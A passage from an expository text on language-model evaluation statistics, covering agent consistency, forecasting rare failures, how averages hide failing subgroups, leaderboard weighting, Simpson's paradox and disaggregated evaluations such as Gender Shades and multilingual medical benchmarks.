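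The study doesn't show that people are more reliable than the best models. On the original questions in the final benchmark, individuals were right 90.8% of the time, and 12 of the 18 models had a higher accuracy over all the prompts. The researchers didn't test people on the variants or ask them the same question repeatedly, so there is no human family pass^4. Someone with a 90.8% chance of success on each of 16 independent attempts would get them all right only 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better, since someone who solves a question once will tend to solve it again.

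### The consistency of agents

Agents carry out many steps in a row, so a model could be more erratic as an agent than on single questions. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 191 tasks. The GAIA benchmark supplied 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and reasoning, and τ-bench supplied 26 in airline customer service. The measure of *outcome consistency* over *T* tasks is

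C = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²,

where *p̂ₜ* is the share of runs that succeeded on task *t*. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. In the long run it contributes 0 if the agent succeeds half the time, though with only five runs such a task still contributes 0.2 on average. With unlimited runs, Model A would score 0.64 and Model B would score 1.

Consistency was modest for every model, and the newest ones tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. An overall reliability score also covers robustness to changed conditions and the agent's ability to predict its own failures. Over 24 months, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. It excludes the severity of failures because averaging could hide rare but disastrous ones.

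Accuracy rose much faster, and Rabanser and colleagues infer that capability gains have brought only small gains in reliability. Part of the gap between accuracy and consistency may come from the consistency formula. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0, even though it has improved. Its pass^4 rises from 0 to 6%. Anyone who needs tasks done, not just predictable behaviour, should therefore also look at pass^k.

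### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Five runs per task, or even a thousand, can't rule out very rare failures. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.3% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). At that rate, a service handling a million requests a day would have 3,000 failures daily.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures with extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima. Even when a model behaves well in every test, some queries are more likely than others to produce bad behaviour. The researchers estimate this probability for each test query and take the ten highest values. After a mathematical transformation, the highest values tend to lie near a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of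 queries. The researchers extend this line to estimate the probability for the worst query in a much larger set.

The method assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution, and that the line stays straight beyond the tested range. Jones and colleagues checked it on Claude models from 2024, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. In their main experiments on misuse, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. Such a forecast is useful as a rough warning, but a factor of ten is a wide margin when deciding whether to release a model. The checks also covered far fewer queries than the billions that deployed models receive.

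The eleven template scores in the earlier box plot show how the second assumption can fail. Extrapolation cannot predict a kind of failure that the sample shows no sign of. The lowest score, 41, is more than nine standard deviations below the mean of the other ten, so a normal curve fitted to those ten would make a score that low practically impossible.

### Faulty and unusual prompts

One objection to all low-end measures is that a search for the worst prompts also finds flawed ones. One example is the paraphrase that turned Blumer and colleagues' question about preference into one about sorting. A larger example is τ-bench, where Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

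Kelly and colleagues had the same problem. They required at least three of four people to answer each family's original question correctly, and 251 of the 315 candidate families passed. An audit then removed 115 of the 251 for ambiguous wording or images, wrong answer keys, grading problems or variants that changed the task. Without the audit, many faults in the benchmark would have been counted as model errors.

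Models did no better on the questions that every person got right. Average family pass^4 was 64.0% on the 86 families whose original question all four people had answered correctly, compared with 66.8% on the other 50. If leftover ambiguity still caused most of the failures, models should have scored higher on the 86. This is good evidence that the failures are real. People never saw the variants, but models failed those about as often as the originals.

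A valid prompt may still be unrepresentative. Every prompt in Humanity's First Exam had made at least one model fail during development, so failure rates on it are probably far higher than on everyday requests. Jones and colleagues add that deliberate searches can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice. But a service that receives a million requests a day will still get a one-in-10,000 kind of request about 100 times a day. Whether that matters depends on how much harm each failure does. Deliberately difficult prompts help developers find faults to fix, but estimating how many users will encounter those faults requires a sample of real requests.

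## How an average hides a failing subgroup and decides a ranking

How large a failure an average can hide depends on the failing subgroup's share of the items.

### The arithmetic of concealment

Divide a benchmark into subgroups that don't overlap. If subgroup *s* contains a share *wₛ* of the items and the model's accuracy on it is *Aₛ*, the overall accuracy is

A = Σₛ wₛAₛ.

If accuracy on one subgroup falls to zero, overall accuracy falls by *wₛAₛ*, which cannot exceed *wₛ*. A model that fails every Swahili item can still score 98% on a benchmark where 2% of the items are in Swahili.

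Suppose a benchmark has 900 items in a large subgroup and 100 in a small one, and an evaluator tests two new models.

| | Large subgroup (900 items) | Small subgroup (100 items) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% (720 right) | 80% (80 right) | 80% |
| Model B | 85% (765 right) | 35% (35 right) | 80% |

Model B trails by 45 points on the small subgroup, but its 5-point lead on the large one offsets this in the average because the large subgroup has nine times as many items. Adding items in the same proportions would make both models' averages more precise, but they would still be equal.

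### Measures of a failing subgroup

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the subgroup accuracies. Evaluators also use the gap between the best and worst subgroups, the ratio of the worst to the best, and a subgroup's share of the errors compared with its share of the data.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 80% | 35% | The size of the worst subgroup and the results of all the others |
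| Gap, best minus worst | 0 points | 50 points | Whether the model is good or bad overall |
| Ratio, worst to best | 1 | 0.41 | Whether the model is good or bad overall |
| Small subgroup's share of errors (10% of data) | 10% | 32.5% | How many errors there are |

A model that scored 35% on both subgroups would have no gap, so a developer could close Model B's gap by making the model worse for the majority. The ratio also depends on whether the evaluator divides accuracies or error rates. Accuracies of 95% and 99% have a ratio of 0.96, which looks almost equal, but the error rates are 5% and 1%, a fivefold difference.

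A nearly perfect model can look bad when judged by the share of its errors that fall in the small subgroup. A model with six errors on the large subgroup and four on the small one has 40% of its errors in a tenth of the data. That share is higher than Model B's, even though the model with ten errors is 96% accurate on the small subgroup.

Worst-group accuracy avoids these problems, but it may be low because the subgroup's items are harder, or because the lowest score among many small subgroups is low by chance. If a report gives the accuracy and number of items for every subgroup, readers can calculate all four measures themselves.

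Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a single figure, Harmony, to accompany the average. Each subgroup gets a mass *pₛ* proportional to

wₛ exp(−((Aₛ − A)/b)²),

where *b* depends on how far the subgroup accuracies typically lie from their median. For *k* subgroups, Harmony is −Σₛ pₛ log pₛ / log k. It equals 1 when the masses are equal and approaches 0 when one subgroup has nearly all the mass.

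By this formula, Harmony is 0.47 for Model A and 0.17 for Model B. Model A is equally accurate on both subgroups, so its value is well below 1 only because they differ in size. A high Harmony also doesn't rule out a failing subgroup. Two subgroups of equal size always give a Harmony of 1, even if the model scores 100% on one and 0% on the other, because both accuracies are equally far from the mean.

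Uzunoğlu and colleagues automatically sorted the items in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks into subgroups and calculated Harmony on each benchmark for 36 models. When they removed items from over-represented subgroups, accuracy barely changed on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions with high Harmony, but shifted substantially on the medical benchmark PubMedQA. The number of items removed may explain some of the difference, because they removed more from benchmarks with low Harmony, and removing more items tends to change scores more.

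### Averaging over items or over subgroups

An evaluator can also average the subgroup accuracies with equal weight, whatever their sizes. Model A still scores 80%, but Model B drops to (85 + 35)/2, or 60%.

This makes the failure visible but the average less precise. Each item in the small subgroup now counts nine times as much as an item in the large one, so chance variation in those 100 items affects the average more. Model B's standard error rises from 1.2 points to 2.5.

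The result also depends on how the evaluator draws the subgroups, because an average over subgroups exposes a failing one only when there are few of them. If the large subgroup consisted of nine languages with 100 items each, and Model B scored 85% on all nine, its average over the ten languages would again be 80%.

### How weights decide a ranking

Let *v* be the weight of the small subgroup. Model A scores 80% whatever the weight, and Model B scores 85 − 50*v*. The models tie at *v* = 0.1, so A leads as soon as the small subgroup counts for more than 10%. In general, if one model leads by *d* points on the large subgroup and trails by *e* on the small one, they tie at

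v = d / (d + e).

The benchmark's makers therefore settle such a ranking when they decide how many items to write for each subgroup, perhaps without intending to.

Some rankings hardly depend on the weights. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of how models use software tools for financial tasks, originally gave two-thirds of the weight to six measures scored by an LLM judge and one-third to three calculated by a program. Giving each type half the weight left the top five models the same. Kendall's τ between the two rankings, a rank correlation based on the share of pairs in the same order, was 0.974, which is the value one swapped pair among 13 models would give.

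Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, looked for hidden subgroups in the response table. On four benchmarks, they compared which models passed and failed each item, then shuffled each model's results among the items and compared again. The original pass/fail patterns were more similar across items than shuffling could explain. Differences in difficulty alone could produce this similarity, because most models pass easy items and fail hard ones.

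They then grouped items with similar results and reweighted them, for example by keeping only the most typical item of each group. Some models moved as many as five places in the ranking, on benchmarks with up to 14 models. Keeping so few items also increases the influence of chance, which may explain some of the movement.

In another experiment, Siska and colleagues drew 100,000 random sets of item weights. Accuracy changed by up to 10 points on three of the benchmarks and up to 3 points on the fourth, a news-summarisation test. On ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, the top two models swapped ranks in about half the draws. On the summarisation test, fewer than 0.01% of comparisons reversed.

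These figures mostly reflect ordinary sampling error. With weights drawn this way, the weighted accuracy on *n* items has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/(n + 1)), almost the same as the standard error. At 80% accuracy on ANLI's 1,200 items, that is 1.2 points, and the highest and lowest of 100,000 draws would be about 10 points apart. The frequent reversals on ANLI mean that its top two models were practically tied.

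Random weights also understate how much deliberate reweighting can change the result. In the example of 900 and 100 items, random weights would almost always give the small subgroup between 7% and 13% of the total weight, while someone who works only in that subgroup's language would give it 100%.

Topic labels might not reveal the relevant subgroups. On ANLI, items with similar results had similar human-written explanations of why a model had gone wrong, such as a failure to add up two losses, but their texts were not especially similar. An evaluator who broke the scores down by topic could miss a weakness in arithmetic that affects every topic.

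A leaderboard that combines several benchmarks can also shift the weights by accident. If it includes two versions of one mathematics test, a plain average counts mathematics twice. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, reduce the weight of benchmarks with similar descriptions, so that two identical entries share the weight of one. When they added copies of existing benchmarks to a collection of published scores, models moved by an average of 0.63 places with this correction and 1.95 without it. Both shifts are small in a ranking of 354 model configurations.

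### Leaderboards with user-chosen weights

If the right weights depend on the user, a leaderboard can let users choose them. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, built an interface that does this with data from Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers to their own prompts and vote for one. The researchers sorted the prompts behind 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 into 53 middle-level categories. Users select and weight the categories relevant to their work, and the interface re-ranks 53 models.

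About 30% of the prompts were about programming and AI, so those users' preferences weigh heavily in the overall ranking. Over a thousand prompts were simple greetings, and 205 asked how many times the letter *r* occurs in "strawberry".

Rankings in most categories were broadly similar to the overall ranking, with some rank correlations above 0.93, but the correlation for data processing and analysis was only 0.60. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for that category. In mathematics, minimax-m1 ranked first, with 138 wins and 30 losses, although it was 19th overall.

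Jung and colleagues tested the interface on ten people who had built or evaluated AI models. This was enough to learn how people used it, but not whether it helped them choose better models. Since the ranking changes immediately with the weights, users could keep adjusting the weights until their favourite model comes first. Fixing the weights before looking at the ranking would prevent this.

Narrower categories also leave fewer votes for each model. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found wide confidence intervals for most models even within a single broad category of prompts. A user who combines a few small categories may have too few votes to tell which model is better.

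Other researchers adapt the ranking without asking for weights. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to predict a separate ranking for each prompt. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) calculates a ranking for each user from that user's votes.

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, argue for publishing a small set of rankings. They analysed about 89,000 Arena votes and found large differences between languages. Grok-4 was among the top five overall but came last of 52 models for the Afro-Asiatic language family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew. They report that five rankings together cover 96% of votes, meaning that at least one of the five predicts the vote closely enough, while the overall ranking covers 21%.

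The 96% is weaker evidence than it appears, because a ranking with large rating differences and its reverse would together predict nearly every vote that had a winner, even if the votes were random. Moondra and colleagues also fitted rankings of up to 52 models to groups with as few as 50 votes, so some of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

### Simpson's paradox

One model can outscore another in every subgroup yet score lower overall. This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which an association in a whole population reverses in each of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Simpson's Paradox* (2004) illustrates it with a medical treatment associated with a higher recovery rate overall, but not among men or women separately.

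The reversal is impossible when both models answer the same items with the same weights. The difference between their overall scores is then

A − B = Σₛ wₛ(Aₛ − Bₛ).

If model A leads in every subgroup, every bracket is positive, so the sum is too. A reversal can happen only if the models are tested on different mixes of items. Suppose two models, C and D, each receive 1,000 prompts, but C's are mostly hard and D's are mostly easy.

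| | Hard prompts | Easy prompts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 60% of 800 (480 right) | 95% of 200 (190 right) | 67% |
| Model D | 55% of 200 (110 right) | 90% of 800 (720 right) | 83% |

Model C scores 5 points higher than model D on both hard and easy prompts but 16 points lower overall. An evaluator can compare the models fairly by applying the same mix of prompts to both. With half hard and half easy prompts, C scores 77.5% and D scores 72.5%. C also leads by 5 points under any other shared mix, because it leads by 5 on both types.

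Evaluators should group prompts by features fixed before the model answers, such as language or subject. Grouping by answer length could make comparisons misleading, because each model influences which group its results fall into.

### Where unequal mixes come from

Leaderboards based on users' prompts are especially vulnerable, because people ask for different things over time and not every model stays available. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Arena listed 47 models as retired and had reduced another 205 to almost no new comparisons. Arena's statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each model a strength *π* and predicts that model *i* beats model *j* with probability

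πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

This adjusts for the strength of a model's opponents, but not for the prompts it received. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated four models on a mix of tasks that gradually shifted from mostly one type to another. Retiring one model halfway through changed their ranking. The simulated strengths were extreme (one model beat another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second), so the experiment shows that the problem can occur, but not that it is large on Arena.

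Missing results also leave models with different mixes of benchmarks in collections of published scores. Lin and Lin gathered 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 148 benchmarks, but these filled only 10.3% of the table of models and benchmarks. Averaging whatever each developer reported would compare models on different tests, and a developer could raise its model's average by leaving out the hard ones.

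*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares two models only on benchmarks for which both have scores, and states that it neither rewards nor penalises missing scores. A developer could still benefit by reporting only the benchmarks on which its model beats most others, because the overall rating combines results from different sets of benchmarks.

Dropped runs can have the same effect even when every model is given the same prompts. Suppose models C and D both receive 500 hard and 500 easy prompts, with the same success rates as before. Model D runs out of time on 300 of the hard prompts, and the evaluator drops those runs. Model D then scores 560 out of 700, or 80%, while model C scores 77.5% on the full set. Counting the unfinished runs as failures would lower D's score to 56%. The evaluator could also compare both models on the 700 prompts that D finished and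 report the 300 failures separately.

### The case for one number

People who choose a model have to rank the candidates, and a table of subgroup scores often doesn't give a single ranking. Rankings may also carry over from one test to another better than scores do, as the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues in an essay on benchmarks from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He calls rankings the main scientific export of benchmarks.

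His evidence comes mostly from image recognition. Models that did better on the ImageNet benchmark generally did better on other image datasets, though their accuracies differed across datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a noisy dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

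Hardt does not extend this claim to benchmarks that combine many language tasks. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare such a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. They tested 18 benchmarks and found that the more the tasks' rankings differed, the more the combined result changed with irrelevant alterations.

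Adding a weak model can change the winner if the benchmark averages ranks instead of scores. Suppose X beats Y on three tasks and Y beats X on two. Their average ranks are 1.4 and 1.6, so X leads. Now add Z, which comes last on the three tasks that X wins and between Y and X on the other two. X's average rank becomes 1.8 and Y's stays at 1.6, so Y leads, although neither model's answers have changed.

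Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, report that benchmarks rank models in contradictory ways even when they are meant to measure similar skills. The rankings agreed more after every model had received the same extra training for each benchmark. But rankings made after this training measure a model's potential, while most users need to know how it performs without the training.

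Lin and Lin's results are more favourable to a single ranking. Their combined ranking had an average correlation of 0.80 to 0.84 with rankings on held-out benchmarks. That makes it useful for prediction, but a high correlation is easier to achieve when the models range from weak to strong, and close competitors could still change order on a new benchmark.

Even a perfectly repeatable ranking can hide a failing subgroup. Every new test with the same 90:10 mix would give Models A and B the same average and hide B's 35%. Koyejo makes the related point in *Compass and certificate* that a benchmark score can guide research without certifying that a system is ready for use.

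Ranking models also doesn't require a plain average. Worst-group accuracy is a single number too, and it ranks A above B. A buyer who doesn't want the worst subgroup alone to decide the ranking could set a minimum accuracy for each subgroup and choose the model with the highest average among those that meet it. A minimum of 60% would exclude Model B, so A would win.

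## What breakdowns by subgroup and question type have found

The best-known breakdown of an AI system's errors is *Gender Shades* (2018), an audit of face-analysis software by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classified people in photographs as male or female. Existing test sets showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They labelled each portrait by gender and skin type and calculated an error rate for every combination. IBM's product had these error rates:

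| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker skin | 34.7% | 12.0% | 22.4% |
| Lighter skin | 7.1% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Both | 20.3% | 5.6% | 12.1% |

The product was right about 88% of the time overall but wrong about 35% of darker-skinned women. The test included about 270 darker-skinned women, far too many for chance to explain the difference. A breakdown by gender alone would have shown an error rate of 20% for women, and a breakdown by skin type alone would have shown 22% for darker-skinned people, so the 35% rate is visible only when the two are combined.

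In *disaggregated evaluation*, researchers report scores separately for each subgroup. They have applied it to language models, grouping results by language, question type or the people a question describes.

### Medical questions in twelve languages

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, tested 56 models on six medical benchmarks in twelve languages, with five runs of each combination. One of the six, MedQA, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. A language model translated them from English, and each model received its instructions in the language of the test. The first run gave these accuracies:

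| Model | English | Swahili | Yoruba | Wolof | Mean of 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.7% | 89.7% | 82.9% | 78.6% | 88.6% |
| o4-mini | 94.0% | 91.4% | 78.9% | 37.6% | 86.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.2% | 87.9% | 72.2% | 65.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.7% | 88.9% | 73.8% | 53.9% | 84.9% |

GPT-5 scored between 84% and 93% in nine languages, but only 76% in Zulu, 74% in Yoruba and 54% in Wolof, a West African language. Its mean of 85% doesn't show the 39-point gap between English and Wolof. o4-mini had a higher mean than GPT-5, although it scored 16 points lower in Wolof. GPT-5 ran at its lowest reasoning setting, and all four models tested are more than a year old, so current models may do better.

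Broad categories can also hide failures. Yang and colleagues class Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu as low-resource languages, meaning those with little text and technical support. GPT-5 averaged 73% across these four but scored 89% in Swahili, higher than its 84% in Korean, a high-resource language.

Poor translation may explain part of the Wolof gap, since medical experts rated samples of the translations in six languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, but not in Wolof. But Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 13 points between English and Wolof on the same translations. Bad translations would probably have hurt both models, so most of GPT-5's loss seems to come from the model itself.

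HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a small medical model, scored 65.1% on MedQA in English and 6.6% in Swahili. Random guessing would score at least 20%, because the questions have four or five options. Many of the Swahili replies probably contained no answer that the grader could read, so the 6.6% is poor evidence of how much medicine the model knows in Swahili.

Yang and colleagues also showed that training can narrow the gaps. They fine-tuned MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, on their multilingual data. Its average score across all benchmarks and languages rose from 42.0% to 57.3%, with notable gains in the low-resource languages.

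### A rare class of Japanese verbs

Errors can also concentrate in one type of question. In *Not All Irregularity Is Equal*, Zhang (2026) trained two small neural networks, much simpler than LLMs, to put Japanese verbs into the past tense. Each training run kept a tenth of the 3,958 verbs for testing. Both networks were about 98% accurate in the main run and averaged about 97% over five runs.

Zhang sorted the errors by verb class. Most verbs ending in *-eru* replace *-ru* with *-ta*, so *taberu* (to eat) becomes *tabeta*. A few need a doubled consonant, so *akirekaeru* (to be amazed) becomes *akirekaetta*. The networks often left out the extra consonant. The doubled-consonant class has only 37 verbs, or 0.9% of the data, but it produced 16 of one network's 53 errors and 22 of the other's 51. Fixing all these errors would raise overall accuracy by only about one percentage point.

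The error rates for the class are probably higher than the 43% and 60% Zhang reports. Zhang divided the 16 and 22 errors by all 37 verbs in the class. But five test sets with a tenth of the data each should contain only about half that many verbs from the class, so the networks may have got nearly all of the tested verbs wrong.

Zhang also tried to show that this class disrupts the learning of other verbs. Removing it from both training and testing raised one network's accuracy from 97.73% to 99.75%, while removing all irregular verbs raised it only to 98.95%. This is weak evidence because removing a failing class from the test raises the score even if the network learns the remaining verbs no better. Also, with fewer than 400 test verbs, 99.75% and 98.95% correspond to about one error and four errors, from a single training run.

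### Essay scores that look even

Some breakdowns show little difference. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, fine-tuned a Gemma 3 model on 480 scored essays and had it grade 12,100 others from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The model placed 77.8% of these essays in the same band (low, medium or high) as human raters had.

The essays covered eight topics, none of them in the training data. Agreement ranged from 76.8% to 80.5% across topics, and Gayed found no statistically significant difference. With about 1,500 essays per topic, chance alone would typically produce a range of about 3 points among eight equally easy topics. The result suggests that the model can grade new topics of this kind without retraining, which is useful for a testing organisation.

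Agreement was also similar across the writers' eleven first languages, from 75.6% for Italian to 79.8% for Turkish. But Gayed found large differences when looking at each band separately.

| First language | All essays | Low band | Medium band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 76.5% | 20.0% | 63.6% | 85.6% |
| Japanese | 79.1% | 63.9% | 91.9% | 51.6% |

The German low band has only 15 essays, so its figure is very uncertain. Within each band, the model gave writers with European first languages 0.2 to 0.3 points more, on a five-point scale, than writers with East Asian ones. It therefore rated many medium essays by German speakers as high and many high essays by Japanese speakers as medium. Both errors lower agreement, so the overall agreement rates do not show that one helps German speakers and the other hurts Japanese speakers. Reporting the average difference between the model's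 band and the human band for each language would have shown this.

The pattern may not be bias. The German essays in the medium band may have been closer to its top than the Japanese ones, since 61% of all German essays were in the high band, compared with 17% of Japanese essays. Gayed could not test this explanation because the public data contain only the bands, not the raters' exact scores. Gayed did find evidence against the explanation that the model favoured languages with more training essays. Korean and Spanish had nearly the same number, but the model scored Korean writers below average for their band and Spanish writers above it.

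### Seventy decisions about hypothetical people

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) studied how Anthropic's Claude 2.0 treated people from different groups. The questions had no right answers, so the researchers compared the model's decisions across groups instead of its accuracy.

1. A language model proposed 96 decisions, such as whether to grant a visa or approve a loan. It wrote a yes-or-no question for each, with blanks for the person's age, race and gender. "Yes" had to be the better outcome for the person.
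2. The researchers read all 96 questions and kept 70. Human raters gave a sample of the finished questions an average of 4.76 out of 5 for quality.
3. They filled the blanks with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups. That made 9 × 3 × 5 × 70 = 9,450 prompts.
4. For each prompt, they recorded the probability that the model would answer "yes".

All groups get the same questions with only the blanks changed, so differences in question difficulty cannot create a gap between them.

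The researchers converted each probability *p* to log-odds, *y* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and fitted a regression to all 9,450 values. In simplified form, for a person in group *g* and question *q*,

y = α + β_g + u_q + v_gq + ε.

Here α is the baseline for a 60-year-old white man, and *u_q* is the model's general tendency to output "yes" for question *q*. The group's average *discrimination score* is *β_g*, its score on a single question is *β_g* + *v_gq*, and ε is the remaining error. A score of 0 means the same treatment as the baseline, and a positive score means more favourable treatment.

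A log-odds score of +1 raises a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%, but a 95% chance only to 98%. Using log-odds makes a preference visible even on a question with a high baseline, but readers have to convert the scores back to probabilities to see how many decisions would change.

The scores for individual questions show whether the average describes them well. A group could average +0.3 by scoring +0.3 on every question, or by scoring +1.3 on half of them and −0.7 on the rest. A bank that uses the model only for loans needs the score for loans. Across questions, Claude 2.0's scores were almost always positive for Black people compared with white people, and almost always negative or neutral for older people compared with younger ones. On average, the model also favoured women and non-binary people over men.

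Tamkin and colleagues then tested the effect of wording by rewriting the questions in six other styles, including an emotional one, a list of pros and cons and a version with typing errors. The direction of the scores stayed the same, though emotional wording made them larger. When the questions used names to suggest race and gender instead of stating them, the positive scores were much smaller, and the one for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Stating in the prompt that discrimination is illegal removed most of the differences, and the new decisions still correlated with the original ones at about 0.92.

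The regression adds up separate effects for age, race and gender, so it cannot show a disadvantage specific to one combination of them, such as the one *Gender Shades* found. The 9,450 prompts include all the combinations, and Tamkin and colleagues suggest adding terms for them in future work.

In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) tested six newer models on combinations of attributes using BBQ, a benchmark of questions about people from different social groups. Some BBQ questions give too little information to answer, so the right response is that nobody can tell. The models usually got these questions right, which left few wrong answers to check for bias.

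When the text did contain the answer, the results depended on which attributes the question combined. On questions about race and economic status, models were more accurate if the right answer matched a stereotype. On questions about race and gender, five of the six were more accurate if it contradicted one. Averaging over both sets could cancel out these opposite effects. BBQ tests reading comprehension, not decisions about applicants, so the study does not show whether newer models would repeat Claude 2.0's decisions.

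### Subgroups that nobody has labelled

Disaggregated evaluation needs a subgroup label for each item, and that label may not exist. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2019) give the example of "lung cancer", a single label that covers solid and less solid tumours, in the centre of the lung or near its edge. A model can miss one of these types and still do well on the label overall. The researchers call this problem *hidden stratification* and found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

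They used three methods to find such subsets:

- In *schema completion*, experts start with the existing labels and the test images, list the finer categories that matter, and label the images accordingly. The output is a score for each category. This method finds only the categories that the experts think of.
- In *error auditing*, a person starts with the model's right and wrong answers and looks for features that the wrong ones share. The output is a suspected weakness, which can be one that nobody expected.
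- In *algorithmic measurement*, a program starts with unlabelled images, represents each as a list of numbers, and groups images with similar lists. The output is a set of clusters with an error rate for each, and a person then has to work out what the images in a bad cluster have in common.

Hospital records often lack the necessary labels. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the failures that matter to doctors do not always match the information developers have, such as a patient's age or sex. Clustering does not need that information, but it can miss some failures. It usually groups images by lists of numbers from inside a neural network. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant features, such as the way a machine took the image. If such a feature still causes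 errors, the affected images may not end up in the same cluster.

### Trees of abilities

Benchmark items for language models are text, so another model can describe what each one tests. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such descriptions, along with a model's score on each item, to list the model's weaknesses in plain English.

1. A language model describes the ability that each item requires, without mentioning the item's details.
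2. An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers.
3. A clustering program divides the items into groups with similar descriptions, then divides each group again, until every item is on its own. The result is a tree with the whole benchmark at the top.
4. A language model names each group by summarising the groups below it.
5. Starting at the top, a program tests whether the model's accuracy in each group is significantly below a threshold that the user chooses.

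The program lists a group as a weakness only if the group and all its sufficiently large direct subgroups fail the test. If a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at basic arithmetic, the program therefore moves down the tree to the subgroups instead of reporting a weakness in "algebra". On the MATH benchmark, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% on geometry problems that need trigonometry.

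The test in the last step accounts for group size. Suppose the threshold is 65% and the model gets half the items in a group right. If the group has 60 items, a model with a true accuracy of 65% would do that badly only about 1% of the time, so the group counts as weak. If the group has ten items, this would happen about 25% of the time, so the group doesn't count as weak.

Zeng and colleagues planted ten weaknesses in artificial results, and *EvalTree* usually identified them better than two earlier methods. They also used its output to generate extra training problems aimed at the weaknesses of a Llama 3.1 model. Training on these problems raised the model's accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as training on general mathematics problems did.

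A model's apparent weakness on one group of prompts may also come from a fault in the evaluation. In votes from Arena, GPT-4 ranked unexpectedly low on a group of prompts about ethical and sensitive communication, well below weak models such as Alpaca 13B. Many of these prompts were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

### Confirming a discovered subgroup on new items

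The worst of many groups, like the worst of many templates, can score low by chance. If a model has a true accuracy of 80% on every kind of item and a program divides 1,000 items into 50 groups of 20, the worst group will typically score about 60%. Someone who reads that group's items will probably still find something they have in common. *EvalTree* has this problem too, because it tests many groups without correcting for their number. Zeng and colleagues suggest taking this into account when choosing the threshold.

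As with templates, the more direct solution is to retest the suspected weakness on new items. An evaluator can set aside part of the benchmark before searching for weak groups, or write new items that fit the group's description. At 80% accuracy, a hundred new items would give a standard error of about 4 points, which is small enough to tell 80% from 60%.

Zeng and colleagues did this with items they had set aside. They placed each one in the tree by its description and found that accuracy in the weak groups was generally below the threshold. They got similar results when they used weaknesses found on MATH to predict failures on a different benchmark of college mathematics problems. This is good evidence that the method finds real weaknesses overall, but each weakness on a list still needs its own check.

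### Separating the abilities behind one score

The methods above group questions by their content. *BenchMIRT* (Allen Institute for AI, September 2026) instead uses the pattern of which models succeed on which questions. It takes as input a table of 100 language models' responses to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six on general reasoning and ten on safety.

*BenchMIRT* extends item response theory, which PromptEval uses with a single quality for each template, to several abilities at once. In the standard form with two abilities, the chance that model *i* gets question *j* right is

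P(Yᵢⱼ = 1) = σ(a₁ⱼθ₁ᵢ + a₂ⱼθ₂ᵢ − βⱼ),

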